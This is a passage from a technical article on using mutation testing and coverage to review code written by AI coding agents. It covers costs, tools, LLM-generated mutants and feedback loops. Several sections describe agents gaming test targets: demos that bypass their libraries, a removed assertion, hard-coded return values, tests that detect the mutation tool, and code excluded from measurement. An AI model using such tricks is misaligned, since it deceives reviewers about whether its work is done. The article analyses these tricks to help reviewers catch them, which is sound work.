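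Sampling is much worse at finding a particular gap. If the gap shows up as only two surviving mutants, the average number Just et al. found, a 10% sample has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of including at least one of them.

*Where Does the Budget Go?* (2026) points to extensive evidence that many of the more elaborate ways of choosing mutants barely improve on random selection. But a reviewer looking for hollow code can still make sure that the sample includes mutants from every new function.

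Another option is to try the most drastic change to a line first. The tools from Trail of Bits can replace a statement with an error, delete it, or make a small edit such as swapping an operator. If a drastic change survives, they skip the smaller ones on that line, because the line is already flagged for review. The score isn't comparable with one from a full run, but skipping these changes loses little information about gaps in the tests.

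Some methods stop the tests early or don't run them at all. *WITNESS* (2025) describes weak mutation, which stops as soon as the program has executed the changed statement. This can show whether the statement produced a wrong state, but not whether an assertion would have detected it, so it can't expose a test without assertions. Predictive mutation testing uses a trained model to predict which mutants would survive. It can save most of the running time, but a mutant wrongly predicted to be killed hides a gap in the tests.

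### Deleting functions instead of making small edits

Betka and Wagner timed ordinary and extreme mutation on the semiconductor program described earlier. Its 11,424 unit tests normally take 12 seconds.

| Method | Mutants | Survivors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme mutation | 2,706 | 409 | 13 min |
| PIT, 7 default operators | 7,989 | 2,176 | 37 min |
| PIT, all 66 operators | 79,350 | 23,835 | 4 h 1 min |

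Running the full suite on every mutant would have taken about 9 hours, 27 hours and 11 days respectively. PIT is much faster because it runs only the tests that reach each mutant and edits the compiled program instead of rebuilding it.

Extreme mutation and PIT's default operators both took about 0.3 seconds per mutant. Extreme mutation finished sooner because it made a third as many mutants. Using fewer operators also shortens the run by making fewer mutants, but the tool then doesn't plant the kinds of fault that the omitted operators would produce.

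Reading the results would take far longer than producing them. Betka and Wagner assume five minutes per finding, which comes to about 24 hours for the 291 pseudo-tested functions and 181 hours for the surviving mutants from PIT's default operators. At the same rate, the surviving mutants from all 66 operators would take one person about a year of full-time work.

In 2018, Vera-Pérez and colleagues compared Descartes, their extreme mutation plug-in, with PIT's default engine on 21 Java projects. Descartes was faster on all of them, and about seven times as fast in the median project. The gap was largest for Spoon, where Descartes took 2 hours 25 minutes and the default engine took 56 hours 48 minutes. For the Urban Airship client library, Descartes took 7 minutes and the default engine took 12.

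The comparison somewhat overstates Descartes's speed advantage because the researchers turned on all of the default engine's standard operators. In Betka and Wagner's study, extreme mutation was 18 times as fast as PIT with every operator but less than three times as fast as PIT with its default set.

Running time depends on more than the number of mutants. Descartes made slightly fewer mutants for SCIFIO than for Commons Lang, yet took 24 minutes on SCIFIO and 2 on Commons Lang, probably because SCIFIO's tests do heavier computation. Descartes is faster than the default engine but misses some weaknesses in SCIFIO's tests. Those tests killed 94% of the covered mutants from Descartes, but only 48% of those from the default engine.

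### Mutating only what changed

A team reviewing an agent's pull request can save time by mutating only the lines the agent changed. cargo-mutants does this when given the list of changes. Its developer, Pool, said in a talk reported by the Linux news site LWN that once a project's tests catch every mutant, it's easy to keep it that way because each change creates few new mutants.

A change can also weaken the tests for code it doesn't touch. If an agent only deletes an assertion from an existing test, cargo-mutants runs no mutants because no product code changed. The manual warns about this and recommends full runs as well.

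Stryker's incremental mode handles some of these cases by saving earlier results and rerunning a mutant when its code or tests change. In an example from Stryker's *Incremental* documentation, the mode reuses 3,731 of 3,965 results and runs only the other 234 mutants.

How well Stryker's incremental mode detects changed tests depends on the test runner. With Jest, Stryker can identify the individual test that changed, but with Jasmine or Karma it gets only the tests' names, so it detects added or removed tests but not edited ones. If an agent weakened an assertion that had killed a mutant, the mutant would then keep its "killed" label. With any test runner, incremental mode also misses dependency updates and changes to environment variables.

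Slow tests can make even these smaller runs long, as in Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network. According to *Incremental mutation testing in the Bitcoin Core*, a post from January 2026, the project's weekly run covers only selected files but takes more than 30 hours. Some of its tests take over a minute each, so running one of them on 20 mutants takes at least 20 minutes.

The developer behind those runs also tried mutating only the changed code in eight pull requests, choosing the relevant tests by hand. Following a limit borrowed from Google, the developer reported at most seven surviving mutants per pull request. Four of the eight pull requests had a single reported mutant each, and each author addressed it. The results are encouraging, but the trial took a lot of manual work, because the developer also checked the survivors for false alarms before reporting them.

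### Asking a language model for likely survivors

Most ordinary mutants either are killed immediately or fail to run, which wastes computing time. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, from September 2026, tested whether language models could avoid this by reading the existing tests first. It gave each model a task description, a correct solution and its tests, and asked for one subtle bug that would pass those tests.

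They used 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 378 from MBPP. Each problem had only a few basic tests, but a much larger hidden set was available for checking the results. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed the basic tests and failed at least one hidden test. The best results came from Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Source of mutants | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
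|---|---|---|
| Gemini, shown the tests | 144 of 164 (87.8%) | 299 of 378 (79.1%) |
| Gemini, not shown the tests | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 87 of 378 (23.0%) |
| mutmut, a rule-based Python tool | 126 of 2,841 (4.4%) | 195 of 3,427 (5.7%) |

The saving in time is much smaller than these percentages suggest, because a model takes longer to write a mutant than mutmut takes to make and test one. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, the model the researchers timed, needed 36.6 seconds per verified fault on HumanEval, compared with 54.0 for mutmut. On MBPP, the times were 22.5 and about 42 seconds. These figures leave out the model's fees. Every model except GPT-4.1 Mini used fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per verified fault when it was shown the tests.

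Few of Gemini's mutants were equivalent. One researcher reviewed the 65 that passed even the hidden tests and judged 49 to be real bugs that those tests had missed, nine to be equivalent, and seven to exploit ambiguities in the task descriptions.

The problems were small, self-contained functions with an average of 7.7 basic tests each in HumanEval and 3 in MBPP. In a large project, the relevant tests may be spread over many files, and there is no hidden test set to verify a surviving mutant. The models also started from a correct solution, while a reviewer may be looking at code that is already wrong.

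The instructions prohibited the model from completely rewriting the function, which is the most useful change for finding hollow code. An extreme mutation tool makes that change without the cost of a model.

### What current tools offer agents

Several toolmakers now help agents set up runs and handle large reports. Trail of Bits released mewt, which supports several languages, and MuTON, a version for the TON blockchain. MuTON stores results in a database, so an agent can retrieve only the surviving mutants in one file or resume an interrupted run. The company also offers instructions for agents on timing the test suite, estimating the total running time and choosing settings. It says having an agent review filtered results gives 80% of the insight for 1% of the manual work, but provides no measurements to support this.

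Atlassian's *Rovo Dev CLI and mutation testing to write better tests* describes similar tools that the company built for its Jira software. PIT's reports on Jira can get quite large, so the tools summarise them and direct Atlassian's agent to the code with the most uncaught mutants. The agent can then rerun PIT on only the code it is testing. Qt's *Introducing the Coco MCP Server Preview* announces a comparable tool for coverage, which shows an agent exactly which parts of a file no test ran.

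An agent can also do mutation testing without a mutation tool. Thoughtworks, which moved mutation testing to its "Adopt" category in November 2026, notes that agents can now edit the code, run the tests and judge the result themselves. It still advises limiting mutation testing to selected packages or recent changes because runs take a long time.

### What to run on each change and what to leave for the night

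With the numbers from the worked example, a team can check every agent change. The initial run and the 60 mutants together take about four and a half minutes, plus a few seconds for coverage. Checking twenty such changes a day would take 90 minutes of computing time, slightly less than one full run. If that is too slow, the tool can start by replacing whole function bodies. A change with eight new functions and two replacement bodies for each gives 16 mutants, which take 48 seconds.

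A nightly run can then cover the whole project, including static mutants and code affected by a new dependency or a weakened test. Jansen's *Announcing StrykerJS incremental mode* recommends an occasional full run because the saved results can drift from the project's real state. The example's 1.7-hour run fits easily into a night. Spoon's 57-hour run is too long, though extreme mutation of Spoon fits, and Bitcoin Core's run has to be weekly.

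Mutation testing for pull requests that edit existing tests shouldn't wait for the nightly run, because the team may merge a weakened test before then. The reviewer can rerun all the mutants in the files those tests cover, ignoring any saved results. In Stryker, the options `--force` and `--mutate` do this for a chosen file or range of lines.

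## Giving surviving mutants back to the agent

Each surviving mutant identifies a missing test, which a coding agent can write. An instruction based on the mutant, such as "write a test that fails if this line is missing", is far more precise than "improve the tests".

### The feedback loop

1. A model writes a first set of tests.
2. A mutation tool runs them and lists the surviving mutants.
3. A model reads the survivors and writes tests to kill them.
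4. The tool runs each new test on the original code, where it must pass, and on the mutant, where it must fail.
5. The cycle repeats with the mutants that are still alive, and stops when nothing new dies or the budget runs out.

The mutant without `sessions.remove(session)` survived the agent's original session test. A model that sees this mutant would probably add an assertion that the old session is gone. The assertion passes on the delivered function and fails on the mutant, so the test stays.

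Running a test shows whether it kills the mutant, so no model has to judge whether the test is good. But step 4 also relies on the original code being correct, which is a strange assumption for code an agent has just delivered.

### From MuTAP to AdverTest

*Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) introduced MuTAP, the first system of this kind. MuTAP used two models that are now long out of date. It gave the model one surviving mutant at a time and stopped when all the mutants were dead or it had tried every survivor. In one example, the first tests killed six of ten mutants and the final tests killed nine. The best average mutation score was 93.57%, on short Python functions.

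The models sometimes predicted the wrong output for their own test inputs. MuTAP repaired these assertions by running the function and inserting whatever it returned, so if the function was wrong, the assertion checked for the same wrong output.

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdverTest, which adds a second agent that writes new mutants aimed at gaps in the current tests. The mutation score therefore falls whenever this agent adds mutants and rises when the test-writing agent responds. On 200 real Java bugs, AdverTest's tests caught about 67%, compared with 61% for the best other LLM-based system and 44% for EvoSuite.

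The researchers also varied the feedback, using a weaker model and 50 of the bugs:

| What the test-writing agent received | Bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Surviving mutants written by a model | 54% |
| Surviving mutants from a rule-based tool | 46% |
| Only the news that some mutants had survived | 40% |
| The lines that no test ran | 34% |
| Nothing, and no further rounds | 26% |

The first two rows differ by only four of the 50 bugs. Surviving mutants and uncovered lines differ by ten, which is better evidence that surviving mutants give the agent information that coverage doesn't.

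These percentages don't measure how well the loop finds existing bugs, because Chang and colleagues generated all the tests from the corrected version of each program and then ran them on the buggy one. They explain that a tool given the buggy version would record the bug as expected behaviour.

The loop can also strengthen tests of whole systems. Antithesis' *Why we taught agents to break distributed safety properties* (2026) describes an agent that planted bugs in the database rqlite to find out whether each of 13 tested properties could fail. Eleven caught a planted bug and two never did. One of those two was the property that a confirmed write survives when every machine in the cluster goes down. (Antithesis sells testing software, and this is its own demonstration.)

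### Meta's mutants for one concern

Most mutation tools plant whatever faults their rules allow. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that plants faults related to a single concern, in this case privacy. Given a description of an earlier privacy fault, a language model writes similar faults into a class. ACH keeps a mutant only if it builds and passes all existing tests, so every mutant it keeps is already a survivor. It then uses a second prompt to filter out equivalent mutants and a third to request a test that catches the fault.

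Between October and December 2024, Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 classes from Meta's apps and devices. It produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed, and 4,660 of them remained after the filter. It also produced 571 new tests, 277 of which added no line coverage, so a system that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded them.

The researchers checked the filter by hand on 381 mutants. On its own, the model had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47, so it missed about half of the equivalent mutants. Deleting comments and discarding mutants identical to the original raised these figures to 0.95 and 0.96. Many "mutants" had only added a comment about a supposed bug, which led the filter to misclassify them. The higher figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a model recognises subtle equivalent mutants. Mistakes also matter less here than in an ordinary mutation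 report, because the engineers review only finished tests, each of which has killed a mutant.

Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). They judged 36% to be possibly or definitely about privacy, but accepted many of the others because those tests covered a tricky case or untested code. The acceptance rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp.

### Tests that are meant to fail

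ACH's tests pass on the code they are written for and guard against later mistakes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls them hardening tests and contrasts them with catching tests, which are meant to fail on a proposed change because it contains a bug.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes catching tests for each risky code change. A model infers what the change is for and lists ways the implementation could go wrong. The system turns those risks into mutants of the old code, writes tests that kill them, and runs the tests on the proposed change. A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code might have exposed a bug or a difference the developer intended.

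This method found at least one such candidate in 7.9% of the changes for which it wrote tests, compared with 1.6% for ACH's method. The five approaches the researchers compared produced 22,126 tests and 231 candidates in total. The researchers contacted 41 engineers about the most promising candidates. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures.

Four out of five messages were false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss one. The researchers described how the behaviour had changed and asked whether that was intended, instead of sending engineers a failing test to debug.

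The method has two weaknesses for finding missing work. Its catching tests have to pass on the old code, so they can't test a function that didn't exist before the change. One of the system's rules also treats a "not implemented" error as a likely false alarm, because an engineer who adds a placeholder almost certainly meant to, but a reviewer of an agent's change would want to see those errors.

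### How much the later rounds add

The loop's contribution is hard to measure because a model's first attempt varies so much. Claude Sonnet 5 was asked five times to test the same module of the Python library packaging, and its suites killed between 29 and 45 of 69 mutants. A difference between one run with the loop and one without it could easily come from luck in the first attempt.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) removed this problem by saving each first suite and starting every comparison from the same saved copy. The experiment used one module from each of four Python projects, with five first suites per module. In each later round, a model received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them. It could only add tests, and each new test had to pass twice on the original code. A run ended after two rounds in a row without a new kill, or after four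 rounds.

When Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote the later tests, it killed on average 78% of the mutants that its first suite had missed:

| Project | Average number of extra kills | Share of survivors killed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| idna | 57.2 | 99% | 97–100% |
| rag-guard | 4.4 | 87% | 77–97% |
| packaging | 24.8 | 77% | 39–97% |
| graph-guard | 5.0 | 50% | 50–50% |
| Average of the four | 22.9 | 78% | 59–94% |

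The interval for the average is rough because it comes from only four projects, two of them Otterson's own. In graph-guard, the model killed five of the ten survivors every time and got stuck on mutants involving tiny numerical differences. Otterson didn't screen for equivalent mutants, so the model may have killed a larger share of the killable survivors than the results show.

The extra tests were cheap. Claude's later rounds killed 457 mutants for $11.14 in model fees, about 2.4 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, starting from the same first suites, killed 523 for $2.01, about 0.4 cents each. Prices per token were similar, but Claude wrote nearly seven times as much text. Paying a developer to read the new tests costs far more than generating them.

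### A false difference between two models

Otterson's earlier experiment also compared the two models, and at first GPT seemed far better. It killed 217 mutants that Claude missed, while Claude killed none that GPT missed. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good, was about 10⁻⁶⁵.

The difference came from the program that called the models. It cut off Claude's replies, which tend to be long, at 16,000 tokens. It then rejected the incomplete test files and recorded zero kills, with a note that didn't mention the cut-off. GPT's replies had no such limit and were much shorter anyway.

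After Otterson raised the limit and reran the affected parts, the count was 5 to 0, with a p-value of 0.0625. In packaging, a lead of 32 mutants disappeared. The other 185 came from a project that Otterson dropped because its reruns kept crashing, so the corrected result is based on better but less data.

No automatic check had flagged a problem, but a reviewer who read the finished analysis asked why those rounds kept failing. The program now reports a cut-off reply as an error. Replies were cut off three more times in the later experiment. In one run, a cut-off reply left Claude with no kills, while GPT killed 39 of the 40 surviving mutants. That run accounts for more than half of GPT's remaining lead.

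*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) reports an even simpler mistake. A mutation run reported 119 of 119 mutants killed, but two tests had already been failing on the unchanged code. The test suite therefore failed on every mutant, and the tool counted each failure as a kill.

Two trial runs would expose most errors of this sort. A mutant that crashes immediately should die, and an unchanged copy of the program should survive. Otterson used a check like the first, and the second would have caught the false 119.

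### When the score becomes the target

A developer normally uses the mutation score to judge tests written for another purpose, but an agent that is given surviving mutants writes tests to raise the score. Agents can meet a target without serving its purpose. For example, the agents that rebuilt a data table for Angular passed nearly all the browser tests with demos that bypassed their own libraries.

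The mutation score is at least a better target than a passing suite or high coverage. In *MuMuTestUp*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where ReAccept, an older tool that works only towards a pass, had to update a test whose expected value was out of date. ReAccept removed the check and left a comment that further assertions might be needed. Tian and colleagues' system turns each surviving mutant into an instruction to strengthen an assertion, and in the same case it kept the check and corrected the value.

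Some training methods also use mutation results. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write tests with a reward that depends 80% on the mutation score and 20% on whether the tests pass on correct code. It doesn't reward coverage, because that would encourage tests that only assert that a result is not `None`. *MIST-RL* (2026) checks each new test only against mutants that earlier tests haven't killed, so repeating an old test kills no new mutants.

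But an agent can also kill mutants by writing down whatever the code currently does. Suppose it receives the delivered session function, which ignores pinning, and the mutant without `sessions.remove(session)`. It might write this test:

```python
def test_removes_session():
    now = datetime(2026, 12, 1)
    pinned = Session(last_seen=now - timedelta(days=45), pinned=True)
    sessions = [pinned]
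    assert delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now) == 1
    assert sessions == []
```

The test passes on the delivered function and fails on the mutant, so the loop accepts it and the score rises. But it passes only if the function deletes a pinned session, which is the opposite of what the developer asked for. When somebody adds the pinning rule, this test will fail, and the correct change will look like the mistake. If the function were only `return 0`, the loop would also accept a test that checks for 0.

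### Tests that protect faults

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests enforce faulty behavior. They took 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version.

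Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they protected the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the generated test asserted that the call should raise it. Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the protective tests through later pull requests, and 83% to 91% still protected their fault at the end.

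This risk is documented for generated tests, but not yet for the mutant loop. The model studied was small, and its task was to cover new lines, not to kill mutants. Nobody seems to have measured whether feedback from surviving mutants makes such tests more or less common. Still, the loop also requires tests to pass on the current code, and that requirement causes most of the problem.

The rule also throws away the best evidence, because a test that reveals a fault fails on the delivered code, and an ordinary generator would try to "fix" the test or discard it. Charoosaei and colleagues could count these tests only because they kept them. Most tests that fail on the original code are wrong, as the 19 that Otterson removed in the first experiment may have been. But when an agent has just written the code, someone should look through the rejected tests before deleting them.

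Better models alone may not solve this, since the code is often their only description of the behaviour. In 2024, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* found that a model was less likely to recognise a correct assertion when the code beside it was buggy.

### Ways to cheat that remain conjecture

An agent could also raise the mutation score by excluding code from measurement, as it could with coverage. If 12 of 60 mutants survive, the score is 80%. Excluding the code containing ten of the survivors raises the score to 48 out of 50, or 96%, with no new tests. Agents can do this, but there seems to be no published case of one doing it to improve a mutation score.

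Code excluded from coverage reports can hide missing work even when nobody is cheating. Since version 7.10, Coverage.py has by default excluded any line that contains only `...`, which Python programmers use as a placeholder for a function's body. If an agent delivers a function with only this placeholder, neither the agent nor the reviewer will see that line listed as uncovered.

Otterson also mentions that a test could detect that it is running inside the mutation tool, for example from a file path, and fail for that reason alone. Such a test would kill every mutant without checking anything. Otterson's experiments had no technical barrier against this, but the paper doesn't report that it happened.

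A test could achieve nearly the same effect by comparing the function's source code with a saved copy. If the mutation tool edits the source file, the test would pass on the original and kill every mutant, including the equivalent ones. Killing equivalent mutants would expose it, because a test that checks only the function's behavior can't kill them. A reviewer can create an equivalent mutant by changing only a comment inside the function, and be suspicious of any test that kills it.

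### Hidden mutants, fixed settings and human readers

The usual way to handle an agent that works towards a known target is to hide part of the target. For example, a team with 60 mutants might show the agent 40 and keep 20 for the final score. If the score rises from 60% to 100% on the 40 but only from 60% to 65% on the 20, the new tests catch the mutants the agent saw and few others. After the agent has finished, a model can also write new mutants aimed at gaps in the new tests, as in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*.

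Hidden mutants don't expose a test that expects faulty behaviour. The test with the pinned session would kill many mutants the agent has never seen, because it accurately describes the current behaviour. The benchmark *TestSuiteBench* (2026) deals with this by having agents write tests from a specification and reporting the share of tests that pass on a correct reference program alongside the mutation score. That works well for a benchmark, but a team receiving new code from an agent has no correct version to run the tests on.

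Fixed settings are a good defence against the agent reducing what is measured. The team can keep the mutation tool's configuration outside the agent's reach and run the final check from a clean copy of the project. Otterson fixed in advance which module the tool would mutate and logged every later change to that choice. The rule that the agent may only add tests also helps, because the agent then can't weaken existing ones. Comments that exclude code from mutation are in the source files, so the reviewer also has to search the change for new ones and check that the number of mutants hasn't dropped unexpectedly.

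A person still has to compare the expected values in the new assertions with the request. The best format for this may be a short question about behaviour, which Meta used for its catching tests. If asked "The function deletes a pinned session after 45 days. Is that intended?", the developer who requested the pinning rule would immediately say no, but they could easily skim past `assert sessions == []`.

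## What both methods miss: absent behaviour and shared mistakes

Coverage and mutation tools work only on code that exists. If a requirement has no code, there is no line to report as unexecuted and nothing to mutate. Both scores can also be perfect when the code and the tests contain the same mistake, because neither method compares the program with the request.

### Perfect scores with pinned sessions still deleted

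The four-session test from the section on mutation testing killed five mutants, but it would have missed one that changes the 30-day limit to 31. Making one session a second older than the limit fixes that:

```python
def test_delete_stale_sessions():
    now = datetime(2026, 12, 1)
    limit = timedelta(days=30)
    ages = [limit + timedelta(seconds=1), timedelta(days=45),
            limit, timedelta(days=2)]
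    sessions = [Session(last_seen=now - age) for age in ages]
    expected = sessions[2:]
    assert delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now) == 2
    assert sessions == expected
```

With a limit of 31 days, the function would keep the first session, and with 29 it would delete the third, so the test kills both mutants. The test also fails if someone changes the comparison, breaks the count, deletes any statement or replaces the whole body. Line coverage, branch coverage and the mutation score for all these changes are 100%, but the function still deletes pinned sessions.

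Suppose a reviewer now adds a test in which an old pinned session should survive. The test fails, revealing the problem, but it doesn't raise coverage because the other sessions have already run every line. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives a similar example. A function call can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success, and the code treats everything except a fatal error as success. Tests for a fatal error and for success reach 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error exposes the bug, even though it looks redundant in the coverage report.

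Mutation testing is also limited here because it can't start until every test passes. A team would first have to remove the tests that expose the bug, so Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) left mutation testing out of their experiments on buggy code in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They found that coverage and mutation scores can both be informative when the code is correct and the tests guard against later changes. When the code may already contain the bug, coverage didn't reliably predict whether the tests would find it.

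A mutation tool can delete the condition `and not session.pinned` and check that a test fails, but only after someone has noticed that the rule was missing and added it to the function.

### Missing paths and faults of omission

In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors, but only if the tests are known to be reliable. They showed by example that running every statement, every condition or even every path (a complete route through the code) is usually not enough. The session function lacks a path for old pinned sessions, which testers call a missing-path error, and testing all its existing paths won't reveal the omission. In 1976, William Howden proved that no procedure for choosing tests can be reliable for every program.

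*Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) uses a broader term and distinguishes omissions in the code, the design and the requirements. The forgotten pinning rule is an omission in the code, because the request mentioned it. If nobody had decided what should happen to a pinned session when its owner closes the account, that would be an omission in the design or the requirements, and even a perfect comparison of the code with the request wouldn't find it.

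The main point of Marick's *How to Misuse Code Coverage*, which Batchelder quotes in *Flaws in coverage measurement*, is that coverage tools help only if they add to a developer's thinking and don't replace it. A developer who writes tests only for the red lines in a coverage report will never write one for pinned sessions.

There is little data on how many bugs consist of missing code. In a discussion on Cook's blog, a commenter who appears to be Marick calls a figure of 75% high and says the share depends a lot on the context. The same commenter found the mutation tools of the time poor at signalling omissions, and gave up on adding more kinds of mutant, calling it a "blind alley". According to another remark in the discussion, people who start from nothing and add code until it seems finished will mostly leave things out, while people who change existing code make more errors in what is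 there. These are opinions, but they fit the results of the enterprise tasks described earlier, where coding agents lost most of their credit to unfinished code and missing connections.

### Expected values copied from the program

Sometimes the code is there and the tests check it exactly, but the expected values came from the program itself, as in the previous section's test that expects the function to delete a pinned session. Zilberfeld (2026), in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken*, gives the example of a function that decides whether a credit card has expired:

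```python
def is_expired(exp_month, exp_year, today):
    return date(exp_year, exp_month, 1) < today
```

A card marked 09/26 is valid until the end of September 2026, but this function treats it as expired from September 2. One of the generated tests asserts that the card is already expired on September 16. The assertion is wrong, but it matches what the function returns, so the test passes.

Zilberfeld's two tests both expect `True`, so they would miss the mutant `return True`. Suppose an agent receives the surviving mutants and strengthens the tests:

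```python
def test_is_expired():
    assert is_expired(9, 2026, date(2026, 8, 31)) is False
    assert is_expired(9, 2026, date(2026, 9, 1)) is False
    assert is_expired(9, 2026, date(2026, 9, 2)) is True
```

These assertions kill `return True`, `return False`, every other comparison operator and a change of the day from 1 to 2. The mutation score is 100%, but the last assertion is wrong. The agent needed it to kill the mutant with day 2, which gives a different answer from the code only on the second of the month. To kill mutants like this one, the agent tests the boundary in the code, which here is almost a month too early.

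EvoSuite also takes its expected values from the program's output, which is reasonable if the program is right. A language model might do better, because it can infer from names and comments what the code was supposed to do.

### Whether models test the intended behaviour

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, the 2024 study from the previous section, tested this with four models that are now old. The researchers showed each model some Java code and a test, and asked whether the assertion was correct. When GPT-4o-mini could see the whole class, it accepted 60% of the correct assertions if the code was right, but only 47% if the code contained a planted fault. Warning it that the code might be buggy barely helped. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, which accepted 92% of the correct assertions when the code was right and 65% when it was faulty. The newer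 model was much better overall, but the fault lowered its acceptance rate by more.

In the study, models also wrote assertions for correct code, and these killed slightly more mutants than EvoSuite's in 11 of 12 comparisons. So a model's assertions can score well in mutation testing even if the model tends to assert whatever the code does when the code is wrong.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used real bugs. They took 318 faulty Java functions for which a corrected version exists and had 11 models write tests from each version. They also tried replacing the buggy code with a description that the model had written from it. The table gives the average share of tests that passed on only one of the two versions:

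| What the model saw | Passed only on the buggy version | Passed only on the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the description | 2.69% | 4.50% |

Seeing the buggy code reduced the share of tests that would catch the bug by about two-thirds. Tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the correct one also became eight times as common, though most tests passed on both or failed on both. A description helped noticeably only when it replaced the code.

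The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests when given fixed code also tended to write the most bug-protecting tests when given buggy code (a correlation of 0.90). The models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. The study left out functions that exist only in the fixed version, so its results don't cover missing functions.

Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults in 145 merged pull requests, and in 92 of them a generated test protected at least one fault. An exception was expected by 37% to 57% of the protective tests, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. When a generated test expects an error, it's worth checking whether the request also calls for one.

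### Reaching a fault without recognising it

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) separates two things a test has to do. It has to use an input that makes the program give a wrong result, and it has to contain an assertion that rejects that result. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs for four benchmarks, and 73,785 of these behaved differently from the benchmark's own solution.

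The researchers discarded 43,272 faults as too easy to find, because more than a quarter of the available tests exposed them. They kept the hardest remaining fault for each model and task, 6,066 in all. They then generated tests for the faulty programs and built random suites from those tests, adding tests until a suite matched the coverage or mutation score of the whole collection.

Suites chosen by mutation score made the program produce a wrong result for 32.2% of the faults, about the same as suites chosen by statement coverage (32.9%) and fewer than those chosen by branch coverage (38.9%). With any of the three, the assertions caught only 1% to 2% of the faults. These faults are deliberately difficult, so the rates for all faults would be higher. But neither measure can reveal the gap between 32% and 2%, because both are calculated as if the faulty program were correct.

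### Hard-coded answers

An agent can make the code match the tests, too. One that has read the four-session test could deliver this:

```python
def delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now):
    del sessions[:2]
    return 2
```

The function deletes the first two sessions in any list and never checks a date. Both lines run, so coverage is 100%. Deleting either line, changing either number or replacing the whole body makes the test fail, so the mutation score is also 100%. Extreme mutation would classify the function as required.

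More tests don't help much if the agent can see them all. It can add a branch for each known input, and the tests will run and check every branch. One case that the agent hasn't seen, such as a list with three old sessions, would expose the function above. Reviewers can also search the new code for constants that match the expected values in the tests.

### Tests written from the request

The pinning rule is easy to find in the request, so an obvious remedy is to have a colleague or a model in a fresh session write tests from the request without looking at the code.

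Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared two ways of generating tests for faulty Python programs written by five models. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults on average, while tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14%. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model in both conditions, so a coverage report wouldn't have shown which tests were better.

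Giving the model the description along with the code didn't solve the problem. Tests written from both caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, while tests written from the description alone caught 13.2 points more than tests written from both. On one benchmark, even tests written from deliberately vague descriptions outperformed those written from the code and the original description by 10.6 to 14.0 points.

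Three-quarters of the faults still went undetected, though the researchers had picked difficult ones. A fresh session also doesn't help if the model misreads the request the same way twice. In a similar experiment, Hamidi and colleagues gave models inputs known to expose a fault and asked them to write assertions from the task description alone. Detection rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but the average gain was about 6.6 percentage points.

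In a much smaller experiment, Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five models write checks for 10 real Java bugs, giving them a written requirement for each bug but no code. The checks agreed with the requirement more often than with the faulty program, but accuracy varied widely between bugs and models. Ma wrote the requirements by hand after seeing how developers fixed the bugs, so the requirements were probably clearer on the crucial point than an ordinary request.

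Tests written this way cause more false alarms, because their author has to guess details that the request leaves open. About 19% of the tests that Zhao and colleagues generated from descriptions passed on neither the buggy nor the fixed version. The share was 43% for tests generated without code or a description.

If nobody wrote the request down, a description generated from the code is a weak substitute. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested caught the bug in an average of 73 of the 318 functions when given such a description, up from 45 when given the code itself. But a description of `delete_stale_sessions` would mention pinning only if the model noticed the `pinned` mark on each session and guessed what it was for.

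### A test for every requirement

A checklist shows which parts of the request have no test at all. For the session function, it would look like this:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Delete sessions inactive for more than 30 days | Sessions of 45 days and of 30 days and one second |
| Keep pinned sessions | None |
| Return the number deleted | The result is 2 |

The gap here is obvious without any tools. Nobody seems to have measured how many omissions such a list catches in agents' work.

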